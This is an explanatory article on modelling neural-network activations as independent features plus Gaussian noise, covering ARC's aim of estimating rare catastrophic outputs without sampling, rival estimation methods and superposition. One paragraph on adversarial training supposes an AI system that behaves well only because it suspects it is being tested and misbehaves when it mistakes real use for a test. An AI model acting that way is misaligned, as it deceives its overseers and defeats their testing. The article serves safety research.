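# Modelling neural activations as independent features plus Gaussian noise

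## The model and the problem it was proposed for

The independent-features model is a probability model of a neural network layer's activations, the list of numbers the layer produces. It treats them as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a random weight that is independent of the others, plus Gaussian noise. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed using it for activations in 2024. They wanted to estimate how often a network would produce some very harmful output when such outputs are so rare that running the network on sample inputs would almost certainly never produce one.

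### Activations as random quantities

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, applies a fixed function to it and passes the result to the next layer. In the simplest networks, the function multiplies the list by a matrix of weights set during training, then applies a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The list that one layer produces for one input is its activation vector, x. It has d entries, so it is also a point in d-dimensional space. In large language models, d is in the thousands.

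The network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations x. The activations have a probability distribution because the inputs are drawn at random, for instance from a large set of user requests. The rule for drawing inputs determines how likely x is to fall in each region of the activation space. If a single number is drawn from a standard normal distribution and passed through a ReLU, the result is exactly zero half the time and otherwise follows the positive half of the bell curve.

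Nobody can write out the distribution for a real layer. Dividing the values of each of 1,000 entries into ten ranges would give a table with 10^1000 cells. Calculating with the distribution therefore requires choosing a family of simpler distributions and using the member closest to it.

The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence. For a true distribution P and a stand-in Q, it is the average, over draws from P, of log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If a coin is fair and the stand-in gives heads a 90% chance, the divergence is ½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Swapping the two coins gives about 0.37 nats, so the divergence depends on which distribution is treated as the true one.

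### The equation

Two quantities are independent when learning one does not change the probabilities for the other. Their probabilities then multiply, so two fair dice both show a six with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. A Gaussian distribution is a bell curve. Its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean) determine it completely. The total of a hundred dice rolls is approximately Gaussian, with a mean of 350 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 17.

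The independent-features model is then

x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_m v_m + ζ

Each v_j is a feature direction, a vector with d entries that stays the same for every input. Each a_j is a feature strength, a random number, often zero, that measures how strongly feature j is present in a given input. The noise term ζ (zeta) consists of d separate Gaussian numbers, each with mean zero and variance σ². The strengths are independent of one another and of the noise.

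To generate a sample, the model draws each feature's strength independently from that feature's own distribution, Q_j. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, sums the results, and adds the noise.

For example, suppose d is 2 and there are three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each feature is absent 90% of the time and otherwise has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The noise has standard deviation 0.1. If the strengths are 0, 1.5 and 0.5, the weighted sum is (0.3, 1.9), and noise of (0.05, −0.08) makes the sample (0.35, 1.82). All three features are absent on about 73% of draws, so the sample lands in a small round blob at the origin. Exactly one is present on another 24%, so the sample lies along one of three spokes. The remaining 3% or so fall between the spokes.

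The Q_j can have any shape, and the features need not be sparse or correspond to anything people can name. The number of features m can be larger than d, as in the example, which is one reason people confuse the model with the superposition hypothesis (the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions).

The model assumes that the feature strengths are independent, but this does not make the entries of x independent. In the example, the third feature raises both entries of x whenever it is present. Covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, measures this tendency to move together. The covariance of the two entries is 0.6 × 0.8 times the variance of the third strength, or about 0.06, and the other two features and the noise contribute nothing. Independent quantities always have zero covariance, but quantities with zero covariance can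 still be dependent. For example, a number drawn with equal probability from −1, 0 and 1 has zero covariance with its own square, even though the number determines the square. Assuming that the strengths are independent is therefore much stronger than assuming that they are uncorrelated.

The word "mixture" is ambiguous here. The independent-features model is a mixture in the signal-processing sense, where sources add up, as when a microphone records the sum of two people's voices. This differs from a mixture distribution in statistics, where one picks a cluster at random and then draws a point from that cluster alone. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, lists "a mixture of Gaussians" and a sum of independent one-dimensional features as separate ways to improve on describing a layer with a single Gaussian.

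The two senses overlap when every strength is either 0 or 1, because the model is then formally a mixture of 2^m Gaussian clusters, one for each combination of the m features. With 300 features that is about 10^90 clusters, far too many to list or fit one by one. But 300 directions, 300 probabilities and σ determine all of them, and changing a single direction shifts half of the cluster centres.

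### Older uses of the same equation

The equation is much older than its use on neural networks. Psychologists have used factor analysis since the early twentieth century to explain scores on many tests by a few hidden abilities. It assumes that the strengths are Gaussian and lets the noise differ from test to test. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent non-Gaussian sources from recordings of their sums. Its basic form assumes no noise and no more sources than recordings. In the 1990s, vision researchers working on sparse coding described a patch of a natural image as a weighted sum of small learned patterns plus noise, with independent weights that are mostly close to zero. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) used an extension of ICA that includes noise and allows more patterns than dimensions, which gives the equation above.

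### ARC's version, with and without noise

In *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson proposed using the equation to model activations and fitting it without samples. A variational autoencoder combines a model that generates data from hidden variables, here the feature strengths, with an approximate method for inferring those variables from the data. They proved that, for a restricted kind of network, one can calculate how well such a model fits a layer without running the network on any inputs.

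Paul Christiano did his part of the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) before April 2024. ARC's companion post, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, explains the paper's motivation and summarises its method. Mark Xu published the post on the forum LessWrong on 13 September 2024.

In the post, a sample is only the weighted sum of the features. Christiano and colleagues add noise in their paper. They write a sample as x = Bz + ζ, where the columns of the matrix B are the feature directions, z is the list of their strengths, and ζ is Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction.

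The noise term matters because the KL divergence can be infinite without it. Suppose there are two features in a three-dimensional space and no noise. Every sample the model can generate then lies on one plane, and a real activation vector slightly off the plane is impossible under the model. The ratio inside the KL divergence, and so the divergence itself, is then infinite however good the two directions are. Adding more features doesn't reliably help if most of them are usually zero, because the samples then concentrate at the origin and on a set of lines and planes. The noise term gives every point some probability density, so a vector slightly off the plane adds only a finite amount to the divergence.

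### Estimating outputs that no sample shows

The post's running example is an AI engineering assistant, a network M that takes a project description and suggests an action. A second network C, the "catastrophe detector", outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. ARC wanted to estimate the probability that C outputs 1 when the project description comes from some given distribution.

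The obvious method is to run both networks on many random inputs and count. This fails for rare events because, as Wu points out, n random inputs give almost no information about behaviour much rarer than one in n. Wu gives the example of drawing a number z from the standard normal distribution and outputting ReLU(z − 10). The output is above zero with a probability of about 8 × 10^-24, so a billion samples will almost certainly all be zero, and the function will look like one that always returns zero. The probability is nevertheless easy to calculate from the formula.

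Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the system on what they find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives several reasons to expect this to fall short. Users may come across inputs that the testers never tried, or may search harder than the testers did. ARC was most concerned about a system that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. Such a system would presumably sometimes mistake a test for real use and act badly. This might happen far too rarely for testers to observe, but still much more often than in a system with no intention of behaving badly. An estimate that could distinguish these two rates would be useful even if it were off by a large factor.

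In the post's example of how structure could supply the estimate, C flags an action only if some internal representation of it is too large in 20 particular directions at once. For each direction, one can find a feature in M that makes the representation large in that direction, and each of these features is active on one input in 100. The estimated probability of a catastrophe is then (1/100)^20 = 10^-40.

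That number is too small to estimate by sampling directly. But ten thousand samples would be enough to estimate each of the 20 separate probabilities to within about a tenth of its value, and their product would typically be right to within a factor of two. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), later used a smaller version of the argument, with three independent conditions that each hold with probability one in a million. Seeing all three hold at once would take roughly 10^18 samples, while estimating their probabilities one at a time takes about 3 million.

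Later work has pursued the same goal with different methods. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried methods that fit a distribution to a language model's activations and use it to estimate the probability of a rare output. By June 2026, the Alignment Research Center was relying mainly on cumulant propagation, according to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. This method carries summary statistics of a distribution from layer to layer instead of the distribution itself. In tests on networks with random weights, reported in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), it did better than sampling when the event's probability was below one divided by the number of samples.

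The 10^-40 estimate is vulnerable because it multiplies the features' probabilities as if the features were independent. If a single hidden cause switched on all 20 together, the true probability would be 1/100, and the estimate would be too low by 38 orders of magnitude. Ordinary neurons are far from independent, so multiplying their probabilities would not give a usable estimate. The Alignment Research Center presents the independent-features model as a way around this problem. The idea is to find directions whose strengths are approximately independent and multiply the probabilities for those directions instead.

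Researchers could already find feature directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active features out of a large set. But it learns from samples, and if those contain no catastrophic inputs, nothing in training favours the features that matter for catastrophe. ARC therefore wanted to fit the model by calculation, starting from a distribution over inputs broad enough to include catastrophic ones.

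Much interpretability research already assumes that features are directions in activation space, and Christiano and colleagues call independence among those features a much stronger assumption. They also warn that a model can match a layer closely overall and still be badly wrong about a rare event.

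## What the model makes calculable, compared with other families

Estimating the probability of a rare output without sampling requires carrying a description of the activations through the network and then computing a probability from the result. Neither step is possible with most distributions over thousands of numbers. The independent-features model stays exactly in the same family when a layer multiplies the activations x by a weight matrix, but not when it applies a ReLU. The model also gives the full distribution of x along any single direction.

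### Multiplying by a weight matrix

Suppose the next layer multiplies x by a weight matrix A. Multiplying a sum by a matrix multiplies each term of the sum, so

Ax = a_1 (Av_1) + … + a_m (Av_m) + Aζ

The strengths a_j are the same random numbers as before, so they are still independent with distributions Q_j. Only the directions change, from v_j to Av_j. The last term is a matrix times a Gaussian vector, so it is also Gaussian. Many layers also add a constant bias vector b, which amounts to one more feature with direction b and a strength that always equals 1.

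The earlier example has directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and noise of standard deviation 0.1. If A sends (x_1, x_2) to (x_1 + x_2, 2x_2), the new directions are (1, 0), (1, 2) and (1.4, 1.6). Finding them takes three small matrix-vector multiplications.

The step changes the shape of the noise, which had variance 0.01 in both entries and no covariance between them. Afterwards the variances are 0.02 and 0.04, and the covariance is 0.02. So a family that requires equal noise in every direction is not strictly closed under linear maps, while a family that allows Gaussian noise of any covariance is. The difference matters little, because any Gaussian noise can be written as equal-variance noise plus a few extra features with Gaussian strengths. Here the equal-variance noise has variance about 0.0076, and there is one extra feature. Christiano and colleagues keep the exact covariance of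 Aζ while they calculate, then give their model of the next layer its own equal-variance noise.

### Mean, covariance and higher cumulants

The mean of x is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by the mean of its strength. The covariance matrix, which lists the covariance of every pair of entries, is

Cov(x) = Var(a_1) v_1v_1ᵀ + … + Var(a_m) v_mv_mᵀ + σ²I

Here vvᵀ is the d × d matrix of products of v's entries, and I is the identity matrix. No term involves two different features, because independent strengths have zero covariance. In the example, each strength has mean 0.1 and variance about 0.123. The vector x then has mean (0.16, 0.18), and its entries have variances of about 0.178 and 0.212.

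Cumulants are a sequence of numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first two are the mean and variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth measures the weight of the tails. For a Gaussian, every cumulant from the third onwards is zero. When independent variables are summed, their cumulants add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its k-th cumulant by c^k. Averages of powers do not generally add. If X and Y are independent with mean zero, the average of (X + Y)⁴ is the average of X⁴ plus the average of Y⁴ plus 6 Var(X) Var(Y).

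Under the independent-features model, we can calculate every cumulant of the activation x along any direction u. The k-th cumulant of u·x is the sum over features of (u·v_j)^k times the k-th cumulant of a_j, where v_j is the direction of feature j and a_j is its coefficient. The noise adds σ²|u|² to the second cumulant only.

The model also makes joint cumulants calculable. These generalise covariance to three or more entries of x at a time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes them as essentially the only statistic that adds across independent variables. A layer with 1,000 entries has about 167 million distinct third-order joint cumulants, and under the independent-features model the m directions and one number per feature determine all of them.

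### The distribution along one direction

Tail probabilities need more than a few cumulants. Fix a direction u and call the number u·x the read-out. It equals

a_1 (u·v_1) + … + a_m (u·v_m) + noise of standard deviation σ|u|

which is a sum of independent single numbers, however large d is. To get the distribution of a sum of two independent numbers, one takes each possible total s, lists the ways of reaching it, and adds up P(first = r) × P(second = s − r) over all r. This operation is a convolution. Convolving the first two features' contributions, then the result with the third, and so on through all m features and the noise gives the distribution of the read-out.

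A computer stores each distribution as a list of probabilities on a grid. If the values span an interval of length T and the bins have width ε, the list has T/ε entries. Christiano and colleagues use the fast Fourier transform for each convolution, so the total time grows as m × T/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the rounding error is proportional to mε, so a model with more features needs finer bins.

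The same method gives the joint distribution along t directions, but the grid then has (T/ε)^t cells. With 1,000 bins per direction, that is a million cells for two directions, a billion for three and 10^60 for 20, which is far too many to compute. ARC's example of a catastrophe that needs 20 conditions at once can still be calculated, but only because each condition depends on a different feature, so the 20 probabilities can be multiplied.

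A fast Fourier transform in double precision makes rounding errors of around 10^-16 everywhere on the grid, which are too large to compute a tail probability of 10^-20 accurately. Direct convolution takes more arithmetic, but it keeps tiny probabilities accurate because it only multiplies and adds nonnegative numbers.

### What the noise does to the density

Once the strengths are fixed, x is Gaussian around the point Bz, the weighted sum of the directions, with density

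(2πσ²)^(−d/2) exp(−|x − Bz|² / 2σ²)

The model's density at x is the average of this expression over all draws of the strengths. It is positive at every point and never exceeds (2πσ²)^(−d/2), so its logarithm is always finite.

The smaller σ is, the more the model penalizes activation vectors that the features can't produce exactly. A vector 0.3 away from the nearest point the features can produce loses 4.5 nats of log-density if σ is 0.1, and 450 nats if σ is 0.01. But a large σ lowers the density near the points the features can produce, because it spreads the probability thinly over the whole space. For a fixed way of reconstructing activations from features, the best σ² is the average squared error per entry.

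A finite log-density keeps the KL divergence finite as long as the true distribution has a density, finite entropy and finite variance. The activations of real layers may not have a density. After a ReLU, an entry may be exactly zero on half of all inputs, but a density gives zero probability to any single value, so the KL divergence from the true distribution to any member of the family is infinite. The part that depends on the model, the cross-entropy, is still finite. It is the average of −log Q(x) over the true distribution, and it differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that is the same for every candidate Q. Christiano and colleagues work with an upper bound on the cross-entropy, so they can still compare candidates.

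### What a ReLU breaks

The point mass at zero already puts the output of a ReLU outside the family, but the loss of independence is more serious. Let a_1 and a_2 be independent strengths that are each 0 or 1, and let one unit of the next layer compute ReLU(a_1 + a_2 − 1). This is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so it equals the product a_1a_2. If two other units pass a_1 and a_2 along unchanged, the new activation vector is (a_1, a_2, a_1a_2), whose third entry depends on the other two. Its four possible values are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which do not lie in one plane. Two independent on/off features cannot produce these points, because they always produce the corners of a parallelogram.

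Some calculations remain possible if the nonlinearity acts in only one direction. Christiano and colleagues study layers of the form f(x) = Ax + wψ(u·Ax), where ψ is a function such as the ReLU and w is the direction in which its output is added. To find the distribution of f(x) along a direction v, one computes the joint distribution of v·Ax and u·Ax on a two-dimensional grid, then moves each cell's probability to the new value, v·Ax + (v·w)ψ(u·Ax). The only error in this step comes from the grid. But it gives the distribution of f(x) only along chosen directions, and the next layer's calculation has to start from a member of the family. Replacing the distribution with the best approximation in the family introduces further error.

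### A read-out with twenty features

An example shows how much the full distribution can matter. Twenty features are each on with probability 0.01 and have strength 1 when on. All are aligned with a read-out direction of length 1, so each active feature adds exactly 1 to the read-out. The noise has σ = 0.1. The aim is to find how often the read-out exceeds 2.5.

A single feature puts probability 0.99 on the value 0 and 0.01 on the value 1. Convolving two features gives 0.9801 on 0, 0.0198 on 1 and 0.0001 on 2. After all twenty the probabilities are:

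| Features on | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 |
| 1 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.0159 |
| 3 | 9.6 × 10^-4 |
| 4 | 4.1 × 10^-5 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^-6 |

The final convolution, with the noise, blurs each of these spikes into a narrow bell curve. The threshold of 2.5 is five noise standard deviations above 2 and five below 3. With two features on, the read-out exceeds the threshold only if the noise adds more than 0.5, which adds about 5 × 10^-9 to the total probability. With three or more on, it almost always exceeds the threshold. The total is therefore very nearly the probability that three or more features are on, about 1.0 × 10^-3.

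A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as this distribution has mean 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 and variance 20 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.208, so its standard deviation is about 0.456. The threshold is 5.04 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian probability of exceeding it is about 2.3 × 10^-7, which is too low by a factor of about 4,400.

Both calculations use the correct mean and variance, but in the true distribution the variance comes almost entirely from rare jumps of size 1, while the Gaussian spreads it over many small deviations. The logarithm of the Gaussian tail probability falls roughly with the square of the distance from the mean. In the true distribution, each additional active feature lowers the probability by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. At a threshold of 5.5, the true probability is 3.4 × 10^-8 and the Gaussian one is 1.6 × 10^-31.

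A Gaussian fits better when many features are on at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks pack features together, notes that sparse variables are very non-Gaussian but that sums of many of them gradually look more Gaussian. With 20,000 such features instead of 20, about 200 would be on at a time, and a Gaussian would describe typical read-outs well, but its estimate at 5.04 standard deviations would still be about four times too low.

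### The rival families

The table compares the independent-features model with four other ways of describing a layer of 1,000 entries. The sizes of the sample, the mixture and the feature set are illustrative.

| Family | Numbers to store | Weight matrix | ReLU | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 samples | 10 million | Exact | Exact | Events much rarer than 1 in 10,000 |
| One Gaussian | 0.5 million | Exact | Exact mean and covariance, then a new Gaussian | All other aspects of shape |
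| Mixture of 100 general Gaussians | 50 million | Exact | Exact mean and covariance within each cluster | Combinations that have no cluster |
| Cumulants up to order 3 | 168 million | Exact | Approximate | Higher cumulants, and sometimes consistency |
| 10,000 independent on/off features | 10 million | Exact | Exact along a few directions, for a one-direction nonlinearity | Dependence between features |

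**Samples.** The Alignment Research Center uses a finite list of inputs as its simplest case. Running the network on each input gives the exact frequency of a catastrophe on that list, but no information about inputs outside it. For the read-out above, 1,000 random samples have a 37% chance of containing no value over 2.5.

Covariance propagation describes every layer with a single Gaussian. A weight matrix A and bias b turn a Gaussian's mean μ and covariance matrix Σ into Aμ + b and AΣAᵀ. After a ReLU the distribution is no longer Gaussian, so the method calculates the new mean and covariance and continues with the Gaussian that has them. Wu explains that this is the Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence from the true output of that step.

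For one entry with mean μ and standard deviation s, the output of the ReLU has

mean = μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s)

average square = (μ² + s²)Φ(μ/s) + μsφ(μ/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below a given value. If the input is standard normal, the output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The Gaussian with that mean and variance is negative about 25% of the time, although a ReLU never produces a negative number.

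The covariance between two entries after a ReLU is harder to calculate. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, gave it as an infinite series in powers of the covariance before the ReLU. For two standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, the series begins 0.25ρ + 0.0796ρ² + 0.0066ρ⁴. At ρ = 0.5, the first two terms give 0.1449, compared with the exact value of 0.1453. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, gave a formula that works for any Gaussian input without truncating the series. It uses the probability that two correlated normal variables both fall below given limits, which they compute from a one-dimensional integral evaluated at ten points.

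Keeping the covariances is worth the extra computation. Kuang and Lin describe a network whose m hidden neurons are all copies of one standard normal input and whose output is their average. The output's variance is 1, but a method that treats the neurons as independent gives 1/m, which is too small by a factor of m. Covariance propagation and the independent-features model both give the correct variance, and the independent-features model needs only one feature, with direction (1, 1, …, 1).

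Kuang and Lin also constructed a case where covariance propagation fails. A hidden neuron equals 2 if its standard normal input is positive and 0 otherwise, and the next neuron switches on only if the hidden one exceeds 3, which never happens. But a Gaussian with the hidden neuron's mean and variance, both 1, exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. So a single Gaussian can overestimate the probability of a rare event as well as underestimate it. Modelling the hidden neuron as one on/off feature of strength 2 plus Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 gives a probability of about 4 × 10^-24.

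**Gaussian mixtures.** A mixture can place a separate cluster wherever the activations gather. As described earlier, the on/off case of the independent-features model, which the software paper *ProSper* (2019) calls binary sparse coding, is a mixture of 2^m clusters. With two features, x is a round Gaussian cloud around one of four centres:

| Features on | Centre | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) |
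| First only | v_1 | p_1(1 − p_2) |
| Second only | v_2 | (1 − p_1)p_2 |
| Both | v_1 + v_2 | p_1p_2 |

Each further feature doubles the number of clusters, since every existing centre gains a copy shifted by the new direction. With two features, the other three centres determine the position of the fourth and the two feature probabilities determine its weight, whereas a general mixture could put the fourth centre anywhere and give it any weight.

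Attias (1999), in *Independent Factor Analysis*, used the same equation with each strength's distribution itself a mixture of Gaussians, and called the result a "highly constrained mixture of gaussians". If each strength has three Gaussian pieces, m features give 3^m clusters. The constraint keeps the model compact, but exact fitting still requires summing over every joint state of the features, which becomes intractable when there are many, as Attias noted in *Learning a Hierarchical Belief Network of Independent Factor Analyzers*. Calculating a read-out's distribution avoids this problem because convolution merges all the states that give the same total. In the twenty-feature example, 2^20 states (about a million) collapse into 21 possible values.

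Limiting how many features can be on at once reduces the number of clusters. *Model-based Sparse Coding beyond Gaussian Independent Model* (2021) counts them by summing the ways to choose one feature, two features and so on up to the limit. For 300 features and a limit of three, this gives about 4.5 million clusters, compared with about 10^90 without the limit. But the limit is risky when estimating rare events, because it leaves almost no probability for an outcome that needs 20 features together.

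General mixtures have the advantage that each cluster can have its own internal structure. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits such a mixture to the residual stream of language models, the running vector that successive layers read and update. Each cluster has its own centre and a small set of directions along which activations vary inside it, and all clusters share the same noise. A direction can therefore matter in one region of activation space and be irrelevant elsewhere, which a model with independent features does not allow. The mixture is less suited to cases where many features combine freely, because it does not build combinations by adding cluster centres together.

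**Truncated cumulants.** Cumulant propagation stores all joint cumulants up to some order K and treats higher-order ones as zero. With K = 2, it is a form of covariance propagation. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* developed the method for circuits of additions and multiplications, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* extended it to networks with activation functions such as the ReLU.

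A weight matrix is again easy to handle, because the new k-th order cumulants are the old ones multiplied by k copies of the matrix. For a ReLU, the method expands the function in Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian inputs, and keeps only some of the terms. This works well for two different neurons in a wide random network, because their covariance is typically around 1/√n for width n, and its higher powers shrink quickly. A neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink, so the method handles repeated neurons separately by expanding powers of the ReLU as well. The number of operations per layer grows as n^(K+1). For K of 3 or more, storing the highest cumulants in factorised form reduces this by a factor of n. At width 256 and K = 3, the reduction is from about 4 billion operations to 17 million, ignoring constant factors.

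The stored numbers may not belong to any distribution. Wu points out that for K above 2 the method no longer amounts to choosing the nearest member of some simpler family. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives an example with a variable X of mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants 0 and fourth cumulant 100. The average of X⁴ is then 103, and setting the missing sixth cumulant to zero makes the average of X⁶ 1,515. The average of (100X − X³)² would be 10,000 − 20,600 + 1,515 = −9,085, which is impossible because a square cannot have a negative average.

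Dropping some covariances to save space can cause the same trouble. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has covariance 0.9 with each of the others. If the unknown covariance of X and Z is treated as zero, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² comes out as −1.2, which is impossible for a square. The independent-features model cannot produce such results, because any choice of directions, strengths and noise defines a real distribution. Its higher cumulants follow from the strengths, so none has to be set to a default value.

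In the twenty-feature read-out, the third, fourth and fifth cumulants are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.17, comparable to the variance of 0.208, so there is no natural place to truncate the series. A standard way to estimate a probability from cumulants is to multiply the Gaussian with the same mean and variance by polynomial corrections. Correcting for the third cumulant raises the estimated chance of exceeding 2.5 from 2.3 × 10^-7 to about 1.0 × 10^-5. Adding the fourth raises it to about 3.5 × 10^-5, which is still about 30 times too low, and makes the corrected curve negative for read-outs near −0.9.

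## How the model relates to superposition

The superposition hypothesis and the independent-features model both describe activations as weighted sums of fixed directions. The hypothesis is about how many features a network stores and whether later layers can read them back, while the model is about how the features' strengths are distributed, so either can be true of a layer when the other is false.

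### What the hypothesis claims

Researchers proposed superposition to explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Only d directions can be exactly at right angles in d dimensions, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. The overlap between directions causes interference, meaning that an active feature slightly shifts the read-outs of the features it overlaps with, even if they are absent. Interference stays low when features are rarely active, because an absent feature doesn't interfere with anything, and a nonlinear step such as a ReLU can remove many of the small errors that remain.

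*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features stored in one number, x = a_1 − a_2. Each strength a_i is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. ReLU(x) recovers a_1 and ReLU(−x) recovers a_2, unless both features are on, in which case x is 0 and both estimates are 0. At p = 0.01, the expected squared error is 2p², or 0.0002. A layer that stored only one feature and always estimated the other as 0 would have an error of 0.01. The ReLU is needed because the best linear read-out explains only half of each strength's variance, however rare the features are.

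*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) turns the hypothesis into a definition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other in the set, and a single decoder (a function from activations back to strengths) must explain nearly all the variance of every strength. In the two-feature example, the ReLU decoder explains 99%. Shi and colleagues point out that a set can meet both conditions without having more features than dimensions, so that must be a separate requirement.

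### Comparing the claims

| | Superposition hypothesis | Independent-features model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | More than d | Any number |
| Directions | Nearly at right angles | Any |
| Each strength | Usually zero | A stated distribution, sparse or not |
| Strengths together | No claim | Independent |
| Rest of the activation vector | No claim | Gaussian noise |
| Reading strengths back | Possible, with small errors | No claim |

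A layer with 768 dimensions and three independent features at right angles, plus Gaussian noise, fits the model and has no superposition. The model can also hold without superposition when there are more features than dimensions (m > d). For example, 10,000 features could have independent Gaussian strengths of equal variance in those 768 dimensions. The activation vector is then Gaussian, and no decoder can explain more than 768/10,000, or about 7.7%, of the strengths' variance on average. This is not superposition because later layers could recover very little about the features.

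For the reverse case, suppose three feature directions lie in a plane at 120° to one another, and exactly one feature is on for every input. The read-out is 1 for the feature that is on and −½ for the other two, so a ReLU recovers all three strengths exactly. But the strengths are strongly dependent, because when one feature is on, the others must be off. A model with three independent features, each on with probability 1/3, would assign 5/9 of its probability to combinations that never occur.

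No choice of feature directions lets the model reproduce the true activations, which are the three corners of a triangle. A single feature can only produce points on a line, and two or more independent features produce either three points on a line or at least four points. Adding noise only blurs these points.

Independence would also make some inputs impossible to decode. All three features would sometimes be on together, and their directions would cancel. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder could distinguish such an input from one with no features on.

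### The toy-model experiments

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested the hypothesis in 2022 by training very small networks on artificial data. Each input was a list of feature strengths, each independently zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The network multiplied this list by a weight matrix to get a shorter activation vector x, then estimated the strengths from x using the same weights, a bias and a ReLU. Training minimised the squared error, with errors on more important features counting more.

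The columns of the weight matrix are the feature directions, so x in these experiments follows the independent-features model exactly, with no noise.

With five features and two dimensions, the network's solution depended on the sparsity S. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At S = 0.8 it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at S = 0.9 it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. The ReLU allows the network to store more because it sets negative outputs to zero, so negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active.

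Larger networks showed similar patterns. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at ½ over a wide range of sparsities, as it does when features are stored in opposite pairs. The researchers thought the neatest geometric patterns might be partly peculiar to their toy model.

*Toy Models of Superposition* assumes that features are independent because this makes the problem easier to analyse. When all features are independent, equally sparse and equally important, there are fewer variables to study. The loss also splits into one term for each possible number of active features, weighted by binomial probabilities. When features are very sparse, the terms with at most one active feature dominate. Because the experiments assume independence, they provide no evidence that real features are independent, and the researchers expected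 real features not to be.

They also experimented with dependent features. Pairs of features that always appeared together took directions at right angles when there was room, and otherwise lay side by side. When the features were less sparse, these pairs often merged into one direction representing their sum. Features that never appeared together pointed in opposite directions.

### What happens when features are correlated

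Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on about 1.6 million inputs built from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive passages, so the true features were known and were correlated as words are in ordinary writing.

Researchers found that interference between correlated features can improve reconstruction. The word "December" often appears with "Christmas", and their network gave the two words overlapping directions, so "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle that matched how often the months appeared together.

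Names connected with the Beatles showed the effect clearly. The network explained more than half the variance of the word "Beatles" in real text but almost none when the word appeared alone. The surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test inputs that contained it. These arrangements were most common when the layer was narrow or when training penalised large weights.

In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder explained at least half the variance, the researchers' threshold, for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach it. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference, which occurs because the network lacks room, from structural interference, which reflects real relationships in the data.

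Structural interference matters for the independent-features model because the model's formula for the variance of a read-out omits terms for pairs of features. These terms tend to cancel if the directions are random, since they are as likely to be positive as negative, but they are mostly positive and add up if the network gives related features similar directions. Suppose 20 features each overlap by 0.1 with some read-out direction, and each is on for one input in 1,000. If the features are independent, the total interference exceeds 0.5 only when at least six are on, which has a probability of about 4 × 10^-14. If they always come on together, the interference is 2 on one input in 1,000.

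Correlation can also mislead sparse autoencoders, even without superposition. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested an autoencoder on features with correlations of +0.4 and −0.4 whose directions were at right angles. When the autoencoder was allowed too few active features at once, it learned mixtures of the true ones. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with known artificial features, stronger correlations let autoencoders explain more of the variance but made their learned features slightly worse at detecting the true ones. An autoencoder's reconstruction can therefore improve while it merges features that the independent-features model would need to keep separate.

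### How large interference is for random directions

Suppose the feature directions are independent random vectors of length 1, and each feature is on with probability p, with strength 1. The read-out for feature 1 is

v_1·x = a_1 + a_2 (v_1·v_2) + … + a_m (v_1·v_m) + v_1·ζ

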